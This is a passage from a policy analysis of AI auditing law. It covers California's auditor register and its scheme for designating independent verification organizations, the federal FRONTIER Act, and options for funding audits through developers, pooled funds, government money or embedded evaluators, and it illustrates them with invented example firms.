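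According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, TechNet and other industry groups objected more narrowly to the whistleblower protections, arguing that federal and California law already protected employees and that another set of rules would confuse people. The legislature kept the protections, which seems right because a system that depends on complaints needs employees who feel safe making them.

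### What an entry proves about competence

An entry in the register proves that an auditor gave GovOps the required information and can legally sell covered audits, but not that the auditor is good at auditing. It also gives buyers somewhere to complain and suggests that GovOps hasn't removed the auditor.

GovOps doesn't have to test applicants, check their descriptions of themselves or read their past work. The Assembly Appropriations Committee noted in April 2025 that the program didn't include evaluating or endorsing auditors. The Act requires a prominent statement on the website that registration isn't a state recommendation.

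Larkfield, for example, might find two firms on the register in 2029. One has spent years checking hiring tools for racial bias, and the other employs biologists who have tested frontier models. Both have operating procedures that cite reputable standards. Larkfield could use their descriptions and certifications to tell them apart only if it already knew which qualifications mattered. It couldn't compare their misconduct records on the website, because the Act doesn't require GovOps to publish complaints.

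The rewrite also made the entries less informative. The July 2025 version required an auditor to describe its methods in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they met recognized standards, and to supply documents supporting any claims about their accuracy. The Act requires only references to the standards and a description of the basis for the claims.

Buyers may mistake the register for a license. As with a license, firms can't sell covered audits without registering, but they don't have to pass an exam to register. Auditors must print their state registration numbers on their advertisements, while the Act requires the disclaimer only on GovOps's website. Even Anthropic, a well-informed supporter, blurred the distinction when it praised the bill as a "simple but important step to designate AI auditors". Designation is a stricter step and belongs to SB 813, the other law that Newsom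 signed that day.

A basic register can still be useful. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that it would help companies that had never bought an audit find an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the new laws were a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. She added that safety audits work best when auditors have a defined set of expectations to check against.

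GovOps could make registration better evidence of an auditor's competence without a new law. The Act requires most registered auditors to follow any professional standards that GovOps adopts, including standards of competence. GovOps could, for instance, require anyone auditing a developer's bioweapons safeguards to have a qualified biologist on the team. Accountants might be able to follow their own profession's standards instead, which would weaken the rule. GovOps would also need staff who could judge whether a biologist was suitable, and a budget for a website and complaints desk may not cover them.

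## California's designation of independent verification organizations

SB 813, the other law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires GovOps to decide which AI auditors are expert enough to be designated independent verification organizations (IVOs), which is harder than running a register. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, and the group Fathom, which sponsored it, both describe it as the first state framework of its kind, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

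Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

### What GovOps must write by 2028

GovOps has until January 1, 2028 to write:

- the requirements for an application
- the criteria for deciding who qualifies
- the procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

It must publish the requirements and criteria online and revise them as the law, the technology and good practice change. It must also hold working groups and report their findings to the Legislature, though the Act sets no date for that report.

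At a minimum, GovOps has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable ways to measure them. It must also consider whether the applicant has people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The Act doesn't define "sufficient", so GovOps could ask for published evaluations and references from past clients, or it could accept a few strong résumés as enough evidence.

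The deadline applies only to the rules. The Act sets no date for the first designation and no time limit for deciding an application, and it does not expressly require GovOps to designate anyone. Illinois's audit duty begins on the same day, January 1, 2028, so some developers will probably choose their first Illinois auditor before California has any IVOs.

### One applicant, from application to suspension

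Suppose a laboratory called Pellworth, with 12 staff, tests whether AI models help people make biological weapons and applies for designation in the spring of 2028.

Pellworth must first show that it is competent, so it sends two past reports and the employment histories of its three biologists. It must also list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. In its main test, a model tries to work out why laboratory procedures failed, and Pellworth compares the answers with those of biology graduates working without AI. GovOps must require whatever documents it needs to check the application, which might include raw scores and old contracts.

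An official could confirm by phone that the biologists work at the organization, but would need another biologist to judge whether the test measures anything useful. This need for expert judgment is the main reason designation is harder to run than registration.

Pellworth also submits its policy on conflicts of interest. Its staff may not own shares in a company they assess, and its contracts let the client correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The Act mentions such contractual safeguards as a way to stay independent.

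Pellworth may run into a drafting problem. The Act defines an IVO as a type of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Pellworth doesn't do that work. But another clause says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to "register with the agency". The legislature evidently wanted to admit evaluators like Pellworth, and "register" is probably left over from an earlier draft. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that a late amendment changed "registered" IVOs to "designated" ones. GovOps should settle in its criteria whether evaluators like Pellworth can be designated.

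Pellworth must report to GovOps and the Legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after GovOps designates it. In each report, it must summarize its standards and methods, describe any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and update its application. If Pellworth accepted a grant from a foundation that owned shares in Larkfield, one of its clients, it would have to disclose the grant. It could redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but would have to explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

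Pellworth wouldn't have to report what it found at Larkfield, how many models it tested or whether any did badly. GovOps could therefore track Pellworth's finances closely without learning that its tests were poor.

Now suppose that a thief copies Pellworth's secret test questions from a badly protected server. Lapses in cybersecurity are among the grounds that GovOps's procedures must cover. The others are:

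- failing to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

The Act leaves GovOps to decide how much notice Pellworth gets, whether it can appeal and how long a suspension lasts. The Act also provides no complaints system or routine inspections, so GovOps might not learn of the theft unless Pellworth reported it.

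If Pellworth were suspended, it would lose its official status but could go on testing models, because the Act doesn't reserve any work for IVOs. Suspension is a much weaker penalty than removal from the register.

### Payment from the company under assessment

An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Larkfield could pay Pellworth $300,000 for an assessment, half in advance and half when Pellworth delivers its report. Larkfield could not make the second half depend on a favorable conclusion, or promise a $50,000 bonus for one.

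As in Illinois, Larkfield could still hire a different organization the next year if it disliked the report. California's reference to market rates is an extra safeguard, since a developer could otherwise buy goodwill by overpaying. GovOps may find this hard to enforce while the market is so small. METR charges nothing for its evaluations, while Brundage and colleagues put even the shallowest audit at $300,000 to $600,000, so the market rate isn't obvious.

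GovOps must also consider whether an IVO has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. Almost anyone who tests an unreleased model needs the developer's help. METR, for example, relied on free computing from OpenAI. A strict reading of "operational" would therefore disqualify some of the best evaluators. It would be more practical for GovOps to require developers to provide this help on terms they can't change after seeing early results.

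### Three designs in 18 months

McNerney's bill went through several versions, and the work of supervising auditors moved each time.

Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms to certify AI models. These organizations would have written their own plans for auditing developers, which the Attorney General could have accepted or rejected but not modified.

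A certificate would have given a developer strong protection from liability. Under the March version, if a certified Larkfield model gave bad instructions that wrecked a factory, Larkfield would have had a complete defense unless the factory's owner alleged intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, criticized this immunity because it would have reduced developers' reasons to be careful and forced victims to bear their own losses. The staff also noted that the private bodies would have audited their own independence, and that Fathom considered itself one of the few organizations qualified to become such a body.

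Amendments in May 2025 reduced the complete defense to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that Larkfield had taken reasonable care, but the factory's owner could have rebutted the presumption with evidence. This was much better for victims, though a certificate would still have given Larkfield an advantage.

The second design replaced the Attorney General with a state commission. When the Senate passed the bill 31–7 in January 2026, the presumption had gone, and a commission under GovOps would have designated the private bodies, now called IVOs. By June, the bill placed the commission in the new Business and Consumer Services Agency instead and gave it seven members:

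- one person from an AI business with more than 100 workers, and one from a smaller AI business
- an academic expert on AI safety
- a representative of civil society and another of workers
- the president of the California Board of Accountancy, or a stand-in
- the Attorney General, or a stand-in.

The commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard describing systems that went well beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" because they would have judged systems against the advanced standard.

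On August 24, 2026, author's amendments removed the commission and gave a smaller job to GovOps.

| Subject | Attorney General, May 2025 | Commission, June 2026 | GovOps, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what a safe system looks like | Private certifiers, in plans the Attorney General approves | The commission, in two levels of standards | Mostly the IVOs, which propose their own methods |
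| Main work for the state | Judging applicants' plans and revoking bad designations | Writing and updating standards, and setting criteria for IVOs | Setting criteria and judging applicants |
| Fees from applicants | Allowed | None | None |
| Value of an audit in court | Presumption of reasonable care | None stated | Relevant but not conclusive |

The Attorney General's version left much of the expense with private certifiers, and presumably with the developers who paid them. It also shifted some of the cost of accidents to people who couldn't overcome the presumption. The commission would have required the most work from the state, because it would have involved writing and updating standards for hospitals, banks, chatbots and frontier models. The enacted law avoids most of that work but leaves many decisions to each IVO.

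In support of the commission, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that technical rules written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, whereas a standing body could keep updating them. GovOps must keep its criteria for IVOs current, but no one is required to keep a standard of AI safety up to date.

### Whether cost killed the commission

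The only published cost estimate found so far is for the first design. In May 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the Justice Department's cost of designating certifiers as "unknown, potentially significant". The committee also expected the presumption to encourage lawsuits and make them more complex. It put the cost of an eight-hour day in court at about $10,500, and at that rate twenty extra days would have cost about $210,000. The committee held the bill later that month, and it didn't move again until January 2026.

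The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which senators had before their January vote, repeated the earlier estimates for the Justice Department and the courts. By then the bill assigned designation to a commission and no longer included the presumption, so senators had no estimate for the commission they were voting to create.

We found no 2026 cost estimate from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, but the committee put the bill on its suspense file on August 5, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). RCRC, an association of rural counties, explains in *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026) that this file is for bills whose costs exceed a threshold, and that the committees often amend them to save money. So the committee must have expected the commission to cost a significant amount.

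But the timing suggests that the committee didn't remove the commission. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists only one change to SB 813, the removal of "contingency language" that would have brought the bill into force only if the register bill, AB 1405, also became law. The committee approved the bill 11–3 with the commission still in it, and the commission disappeared from the bill 11 days later.

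A more likely reason is that McNerney and Bauer-Kahan wanted their two bills to fit together. The Senate rewrote AB 1405 on August 25, a day after GovOps took over SB 813, and an August 26 amendment gave SB 813 the definition of a covered audit that is now in both laws. Placing both programs in one agency avoids much duplication. The change may also have been meant to satisfy opponents. Seven senators had voted against the January version, but the final bill passed the Assembly 67–6 and the Senate 39–0.

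Cost could still have influenced McNerney, since using an existing agency is generally cheaper than creating a commission, but the published record doesn't show that it did.

### No fees and no appropriation

The drafts of May 2025 and January 2026 let the state charge fees. The Attorney General under the first draft, and the commission under the second, could have charged applicants and designated bodies enough to offset the reasonable cost of the program. The June 2026 rewrite deleted this power, and nobody restored it when GovOps took over. (The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still mentions the commission and its fees, but it describes an older draft.)

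The enacted law gives GovOps no power to charge fees, and its official digest is marked "Appropriation: NO". GovOps therefore can't rely on applicants to pay for the program and has received no money to start it. The register's fees are unlikely to help, because AB 1405 caps them at the reasonable cost of running the register.

This leaves taxpayers to pay, through either GovOps's existing budget or a later appropriation. California's budget year starts on July 1, and the 2026–27 year had already begun when Newsom signed the Act. If GovOps has to wait for the next regular budget, new money will arrive in July 2027, six months before the criteria are due. GovOps could start earlier by borrowing staff from other work, but few of them are likely to be biologists or specialists in AI deception.

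The lack of money could easily lower the standard of the criteria. Asking whether an applicant has a conflict-of-interest policy costs much less than finding out whether its tests work, so the agency might ask mainly about policies. Designation would then prove little more than registration does.

Free applications help small evaluators. If the program cost $1 million a year and ten IVOs split the cost equally, each would owe $100,000, a third of the price of the records-only audit in the Illinois example. Some of the most skilled laboratories might not apply at that price. But weak firms can also apply at no cost, and GovOps staff have to read their applications. A small application fee, with taxpayers covering the rest, would probably have been the best arrangement, but adopting it now would take another law.

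### Seven people and every use of AI

The California Chamber of Commerce made the strongest objection to the commission, arguing that no "seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to evaluate standards in medicine, finance, transport and the many other fields where AI is used. It contrasted the commission with established standards bodies, which can bring together thousands of experts in specialized committees over many years.

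The Chamber was right that seven people couldn't do this alone, but few commissions work alone. The bill already required working groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested having these groups draft individual standards and make recommendations to the full commission, or giving the commission more staff from its parent agency. Commissioners without medical knowledge can still ask sensible questions about a draft written by doctors and engineers.

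The committee's amendments also required the commission to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies had already completed for similar purposes. The Act keeps both provisions but applies them to GovOps instead of the commission. For example, if Larkfield's auditors had already tested its computer security for another regulator, Larkfield shouldn't have to pay for the same test again.

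GovOps could quickly adapt accountants' rules on independence and record-keeping, and AEF-1's rules on access and conflicts of interest. But there is no settled standard it could adapt for testing whether a model would help someone culture a pathogen.

The enacted law addresses the Chamber's objection mostly by requiring less of GovOps, which has to write only criteria for recognizing competent assessors, not a safety standard for each industry. But recognizing a competent assessor of medical AI still requires medical knowledge. GovOps could deal with this by designating IVOs for particular fields, as the Attorney General's certifiers could have specialized in one part of the market. The Act neither requires nor forbids this. Without such limits, Pellworth could use a designation based on its expertise in biology to sell assessments of mortgage software.

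The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers' employees will help choose the criteria for the people who examine developers. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and those from rival companies may oppose rules that would favor a single firm, but they might all agree on rules that are easy to satisfy. The Act doesn't say how many seats each side gets, and it doesn't provide any pay. The lack of pay matters more to a small non-profit than to a developer that can lend an engineer for a month.

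The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and a chance to comment before an agency adopts general rules. The committee suggested tying the standards to that process. SB 813 doesn't mention the Act or exempt GovOps from it, so GovOps will presumably have to follow it for at least some of the criteria. That would make the criteria fairer but take up several months of a short timetable.

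TechNet raised the separate concern that developers would face several incompatible sets of best practices, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut was considering a pilot program. The duty to align with existing standards helps, but it binds only California.

### Reasons to buy an audit that nobody requires

In January 2026, after the presumption had been removed, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The complaint still applies to the enacted law, whose only explicit incentive concerns lawsuits over harm from an AI system. In such a lawsuit, the fact that an audit took place in accordance with a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

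The factory's owner can therefore argue that Larkfield was careless despite the audit, and the court can agree. Larkfield can cite the audit as evidence of care, but it could probably have done so without the Act, since courts generally admit relevant evidence. The clause therefore mainly avoids a dispute over whether the audit is relevant.

An invented example shows how much the incentive shrank. Suppose Larkfield has a 10% chance each year of facing a $50 million claim and, without an audit, would lose half of such cases. Its expected loss without an audit is then $2.5 million a year. The table's probabilities of losing a case are guesses.

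| Legal effect | Chance of losing the case | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defense (March 2025) | 0% | $2.5 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care (May 2025) | 20% | $1.5 million |
| Relevant but not conclusive (enacted) | 45% | $250,000 |

An audit at AAL-2 cost about $1.13 million in the earlier example. The legal protection in either of the 2025 versions would have been worth more than that to the developer, but the protection in the enacted clause is worth slightly less than even a $300,000 audit of records. The legislature was still right to drop the stronger protections, because they would have given developers a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier and left victims to bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

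The clause is also limited to audits that follow a standard "identified under this chapter", and GovOps might identify standards for choosing IVOs without identifying any for the audits themselves. The auditor doesn't have to be an IVO, so Larkfield could hire an undesignated firm, have it follow an identified standard and get the same benefit in court.

A bad report could hurt Larkfield too. If Pellworth found that the model helped with weapons and Larkfield released it anyway, a victim's lawyer could use the report against Larkfield. A cautious developer might therefore avoid commissioning an audit. That could change if audits became common, because the lawyer could then question why Larkfield had skipped one.

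Demand is therefore more likely to come from outside the Act. No official in Illinois checks auditors' competence, so a developer there could use a California designation as evidence that it chose a competent firm. This could be the designation's main use in its first few years. Insurers and large customers might also prefer IVOs, and a federal draft bill would license auditors under the same name. For anyone to rely on the title, GovOps would have to make it hard enough to get.

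California might later create demand itself by requiring audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several bills that had proposed mandatory AI audits, including an early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. That version would have required a yearly independent audit much like the one Illinois adopted. As of July 2026, none of these requirements had become law, but two pending bills would require yearly audits of companion chatbots.

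The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards, rather than a lack of interest in audits. It cited a letter in which business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". If the committee is right, SB 813 could be worthwhile even if few developers volunteer, because a future legislature could require audits from IVOs without first having to create them. But auditors need clients to stay in business and improve at the work. If GovOps designated five IVOs in 2028 and nobody hired them, only two might be left by the time audits became mandatory.

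## Federal licensing, pooled funding and evaluators inside companies

A federal law could create the demand for auditors that California's scheme lacks. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required large frontier developers to hire federally licensed auditors. The draft calls these auditors IVOs, as California does. Its sponsors circulated it to get comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

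### The June draft

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would have issued the licenses. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire an IVO. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audits would take place every six months and that auditors would have full access to the company's records, staff and systems.

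The auditor would have had to check whether the developer followed its safety framework and judge whether the framework was good enough. Illinois requires only the first. The auditor would then have reported to CAISI, which could have revoked the auditor's license for losing its independence, using obsolete methods or breaking the rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that IVOs could have referred violations to the US Attorney General, or to state attorneys general who had asked to receive them.

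The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it collect fees from IVOs and developers. CAISI currently gets $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later, and this one covered all of CAISI's work, including its own tests of models. A tenth of that, $10 million, would have paid for 25 licensing specialists at $400,000 each. The draft also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, which would have helped it compete with the companies for them.

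### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier developers as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into two tiers based on the revenue and AI spending of each developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

A developer counts as "large" if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must buy a yearly compliance audit, but the auditor doesn't need a license. The audit rules closely follow the Illinois Act, with a few improvements, such as giving the auditor an express right of access to staff and systems.

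A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must buy the compliance audit and retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The developer picks the IVO, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive account from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

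Suppose Larkfield has grown into a very large developer and hires Pellworth, the invented biology laboratory, which now has a federal license. On March 1, Pellworth sends its report to Larkfield and the government at the same time. Larkfield has until March 15 to tell Pellworth how it will fix the problems, and Pellworth then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. By March 31, Larkfield must send its own response to the government and publish a redacted copy of the report. If Pellworth decides at any point that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

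This system is much stronger than Illinois's, mainly because officials can read the unredacted report and order a second assessment to check the first. But Pellworth would have to apply a very difficult standard. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely each is. If a Larkfield model was expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a cyberattack costing $1 trillion, it would pass as long as the chance of the attack was below 2%. One honest auditor might put the chance at 1% and another at 4%, and no existing test could show which was right.

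The license rules also encourage auditors to be cautious, because an IVO loses its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. To protect itself, Pellworth might list every weakness it could think of, including trivial ones. That is better than an incentive to stay silent, but it could make the important findings harder to notice.

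The bill would give IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's willful misconduct. If a dangerous model destroyed a factory, the owner couldn't sue Pellworth for the damage, even if Pellworth had knowingly approved the model. The immunity doesn't clearly cover a developer's lawsuit over an honest report, which a small auditor may fear more than a lawsuit over a catastrophe. Congress could improve the bill by protecting honest reports more and dishonest ones less.

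### An office without a budget

The bill assigns licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for creating this position in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and the licensing of IVOs, among other subjects. To license an applicant, the office would have to find every element of the applicant's plan for assessing developers adequate, which requires the same rare experts as the audits.

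The new bill drops the $100 million a year, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists no appropriation. The Under Secretary must charge developers enough to cover the cost of registering them, but the IVO licensing rules include no similar fee. California's designation program has the same problem, and a federal office that had to pay for experts out of the Commerce Department's existing budget would probably do a shallow job of licensing too.

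The bill handles the shortage of auditors better than Illinois, which critics say requires audits before anyone can perform them. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. However, an Under Secretary who disliked the law could postpone this requirement indefinitely by licensing none. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so this would be easy for an administration that preferred voluntary measures.

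### What would happen to the Illinois audit

The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Because President Trump can still veto bills, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

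The sponsors have changed their approach to state laws twice:

| Version | Effect on state audit laws |
|---|---|
| June draft | Displaces state laws aimed at the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in auditing and two related areas |
| Trahan's revision, November 19 | Overrides weaker state laws and keeps more protective ones |

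Trahan's office names the Illinois Act among the laws the July clause targets. The word "new" could be read to spare a law Illinois had already passed, but the sponsors don't seem to have meant this. The clause would more clearly block a bill like the one in the New York State Senate that would make large developers hire an outside verifier every year. California's register and its designation program would probably survive, because they regulate auditors and the clause protects developers.

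The November revision would create a federal floor. Trahan has published only a summary, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that the full text hadn't appeared. It isn't obvious whether the federal bill or the Illinois Act is more protective. The Illinois Act covers a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent only $800 million on AI in three years, and the federal bill doesn't. But the federal bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day, while Illinois's maximum is $3 million for a repeat violation. Congress would need to specify whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions, and who makes the comparison.

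The trade association CCIA estimates that displacing state AI laws would save about $600 billion through 2035. This figure is of little use here because it relies on CCIA's own assumptions and most of it is tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

A better argument for a single national audit is that it would avoid duplicate work. Under the assumptions used for Illinois, if ten states each required eight developers to buy a separate records-only audit, the work would take 66 full-time auditors instead of seven. But states could avoid most of this duplication by accepting one another's audits, and the Illinois Act already allows a suitable federal rule to substitute for its own.

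At a debate in December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The freeze was in the June draft, not the current bill, but his point applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date. Under such a ban, states could do nothing if Congress set a weak audit standard and failed to update it.

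### Anthropic's framework and the question of who pays

Under the federal bill, very large developers would still choose their IVOs and presumably pay them. This conflicts with the bill's requirement that an IVO prove it is independent of the AI industry, since an IVO that worked only for very large developers would get all its income from that industry. The bill would require disclosure of IVOs' funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report yearly on their independence. These measures would help people notice when an IVO isn't independent, but they wouldn't remove the cause.

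Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 calls for evaluators to have access to models and freedom to publish what they find. It also raises the possibility of licensing evaluators and suggests that the government or a pooled fund should pay them. Freedom to publish would have made a real difference to METR's report on OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI cut most of the quoted reasoning from it. With government or pooled funding, developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly.

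### How a pooled fund could work

A pooled fund must collect money, choose an evaluator for each company and pay the evaluators. In the following hypothetical version, the fund covers eight developers and pays for one AAL-2 audit of each per year, at the $1.13 million per audit estimated earlier.

The audits cost about $9 million. The fund also reserves $1 million for two incident investigations the size of METR's and spends $1 million on five staff, so it needs $11 million a year. An equal split would charge each developer about $1.4 million. If developers paid in proportion to revenue, one with 40% of the group's revenue would owe $4.4 million, and Larkfield, with 1%, would owe $110,000. Charging by revenue is fairer to small companies but gives the biggest one more power over the fund. If that company left a voluntary fund, the remaining $6.6 million would pay for only four of the other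 seven audits after the reserve and staff costs.

To choose Larkfield's evaluator, the fund starts with five qualified organizations. It excludes one that sold Larkfield consulting services last year and another whose lead biologist has applied for a job there. It then picks one of the remaining three at random. Larkfield may object to an evaluator for a specific reason, such as close ties to a rival, but can't request a particular one. After three years, the fund must assign a different evaluator.

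The fund pays a fixed rate of $7,700 per person-week. Pellworth gets half the fee at the start and half when the fund's reviewers confirm that it did the agreed work. The reviewers check the methods but have no say over the conclusion. If Pellworth finds something alarming and needs three more weeks, it asks the fund for the money, and Larkfield can't refuse. This is a big advantage over a fixed-price contract with the developer.

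Several conflicts survive:

- Pellworth might now get all its income from the fund, so the fund's managers could punish a report they disliked by finding reasons to exclude Pellworth from the next draw.
- If the developers control the fund's board, they could all favor easy audits. A developer might also want harsh audits for its rivals, so the board should have no members from either developers or evaluators.
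- Pellworth's staff may still hope for well-paid jobs at Larkfield.
- Larkfield still controls access to its models and computers, and could be slow or stingy with both.

The first two problems depend on who runs the fund, and a government could deal with them by appointing an independent board. Waiting periods for job changes would reduce the third. Solving the fourth requires a legal right of access, because the fund can pay Pellworth to examine a model but can't make Larkfield hand it over.

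The companies that most need an audit would also be the hardest to bring into a voluntary fund, since careless developers have the strongest reason to stay out. A compulsory levy, like those already used in financial audit and under the EU's Digital Services Act, would solve this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to embedding third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company on a continuing basis. An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as people make them. If Larkfield's staff tested the wrong version of a model, she could point this out the next day, while an auditor who comes once a year might find the mistake eight months after the release.

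METR is the evaluator at Anthropic and has the employee-level access and freedom from a veto described earlier. It takes no payment for evaluations, so its donors presumably pay the evaluators' salaries.

OpenAI's commitment is less clear. Apollo Research, METR and Redwood have all worked inside the company, but on separate, temporary projects, each with its own subject. An evaluator with a permanent position there could investigate each new concern without negotiating another agreement.

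Suppose each developer needed two embedded evaluators at $400,000 a year each. For eight developers, this would take 16 specialists away from other work and cost $6.4 million a year, less than the $9 million for eight AAL-2 audits. However, two people could easily miss things that a larger audit team would find, so companies should use embedded evaluators in addition to audits.

Embedded evaluators may also lose some of their independence. Someone who eats lunch with Larkfield's engineers every day will probably come to like them, and may start to accept their assumptions about which risks matter. Replacing the evaluators every year or two would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. The commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI are also voluntary, so either company could decline to renew the arrangement if an evaluator published something very damaging.

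### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI with President Trump. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and focuses largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

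The promise of an external auditor has some value. It covers five companies that would almost certainly need an audit under the Illinois Act, and they could keep it more than a year before Illinois requires anything. Journalists and investors can also ask the companies about it because it is public.

But nobody can fine a signatory for breaking the promise. The companies also don't need anyone's approval for their choice of auditor, so one could hire METR and another a firm that had never tested a frontier model, and both could say they had an external auditor. An auditor would have no legal right to see an unreleased model. The accord is voluntary and doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. The signatories that Associated Press names don't include Microsoft or Amazon, which were both in the central guess of eight developers for Illinois.

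The accord would be more useful if each signatory published its auditor's name, the standard the auditor used and the parts of the company it could examine. This would cost almost nothing, and outsiders could then see which companies had bought a serious audit.

### Developer, pooled or public money

The table compares the three ways to pay, using the estimate of $9 million a year for eight AAL-2 audits.

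| | Developer pays | Pooled fund pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weakest, because the developer can replace a strict auditor | Better, if developers don't run the fund or choose evaluators | No commercial client, but politicians control the budget |
| Speed | Can start as soon as both sides sign | Slow to set up, then fairly quick | Usually has to wait for a budget and for hiring |
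| Access | Depends on the developer's goodwill or a law | The same | Strongest, if the law gives examiners powers of inspection |
| Yearly cost to taxpayers | Only the cost of supervision | Only the cost of supervision, if developers fill the fund | About $9 million plus administration |

The best argument for having developers pay for audits is that this already works well enough to start. Illinois chose it, and a company can hire an auditor next month without waiting for a legislature to design a fund. It also makes the companies that create the risk pay. Trahan's office argues that private IVOs are more agile than a federal regulator, which seems right for choosing tests and hiring specialists. Saving taxpayers money is a weaker argument than it sounds, because $9 million is little for the federal government.

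Pooled payment can keep most of this flexibility while stopping developers from choosing a lenient auditor. It also lets a small evaluator refuse to soften a report without risking its biggest client. Developers still pay for the audits. The main argument against pooled payment is that someone must set up the fund and keep its contributors from controlling it, and there is little experience of doing this for frontier AI.

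Public funding is the best choice when an audit needs powers or information that only a government has. *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, proposes involving the intelligence agencies in model evaluations because classified information may affect whether a model is safe to release. A private auditor without security clearances can't take that information into account. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants the government to examine every covered developer from the start. It would let accredited private verifiers add to this work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

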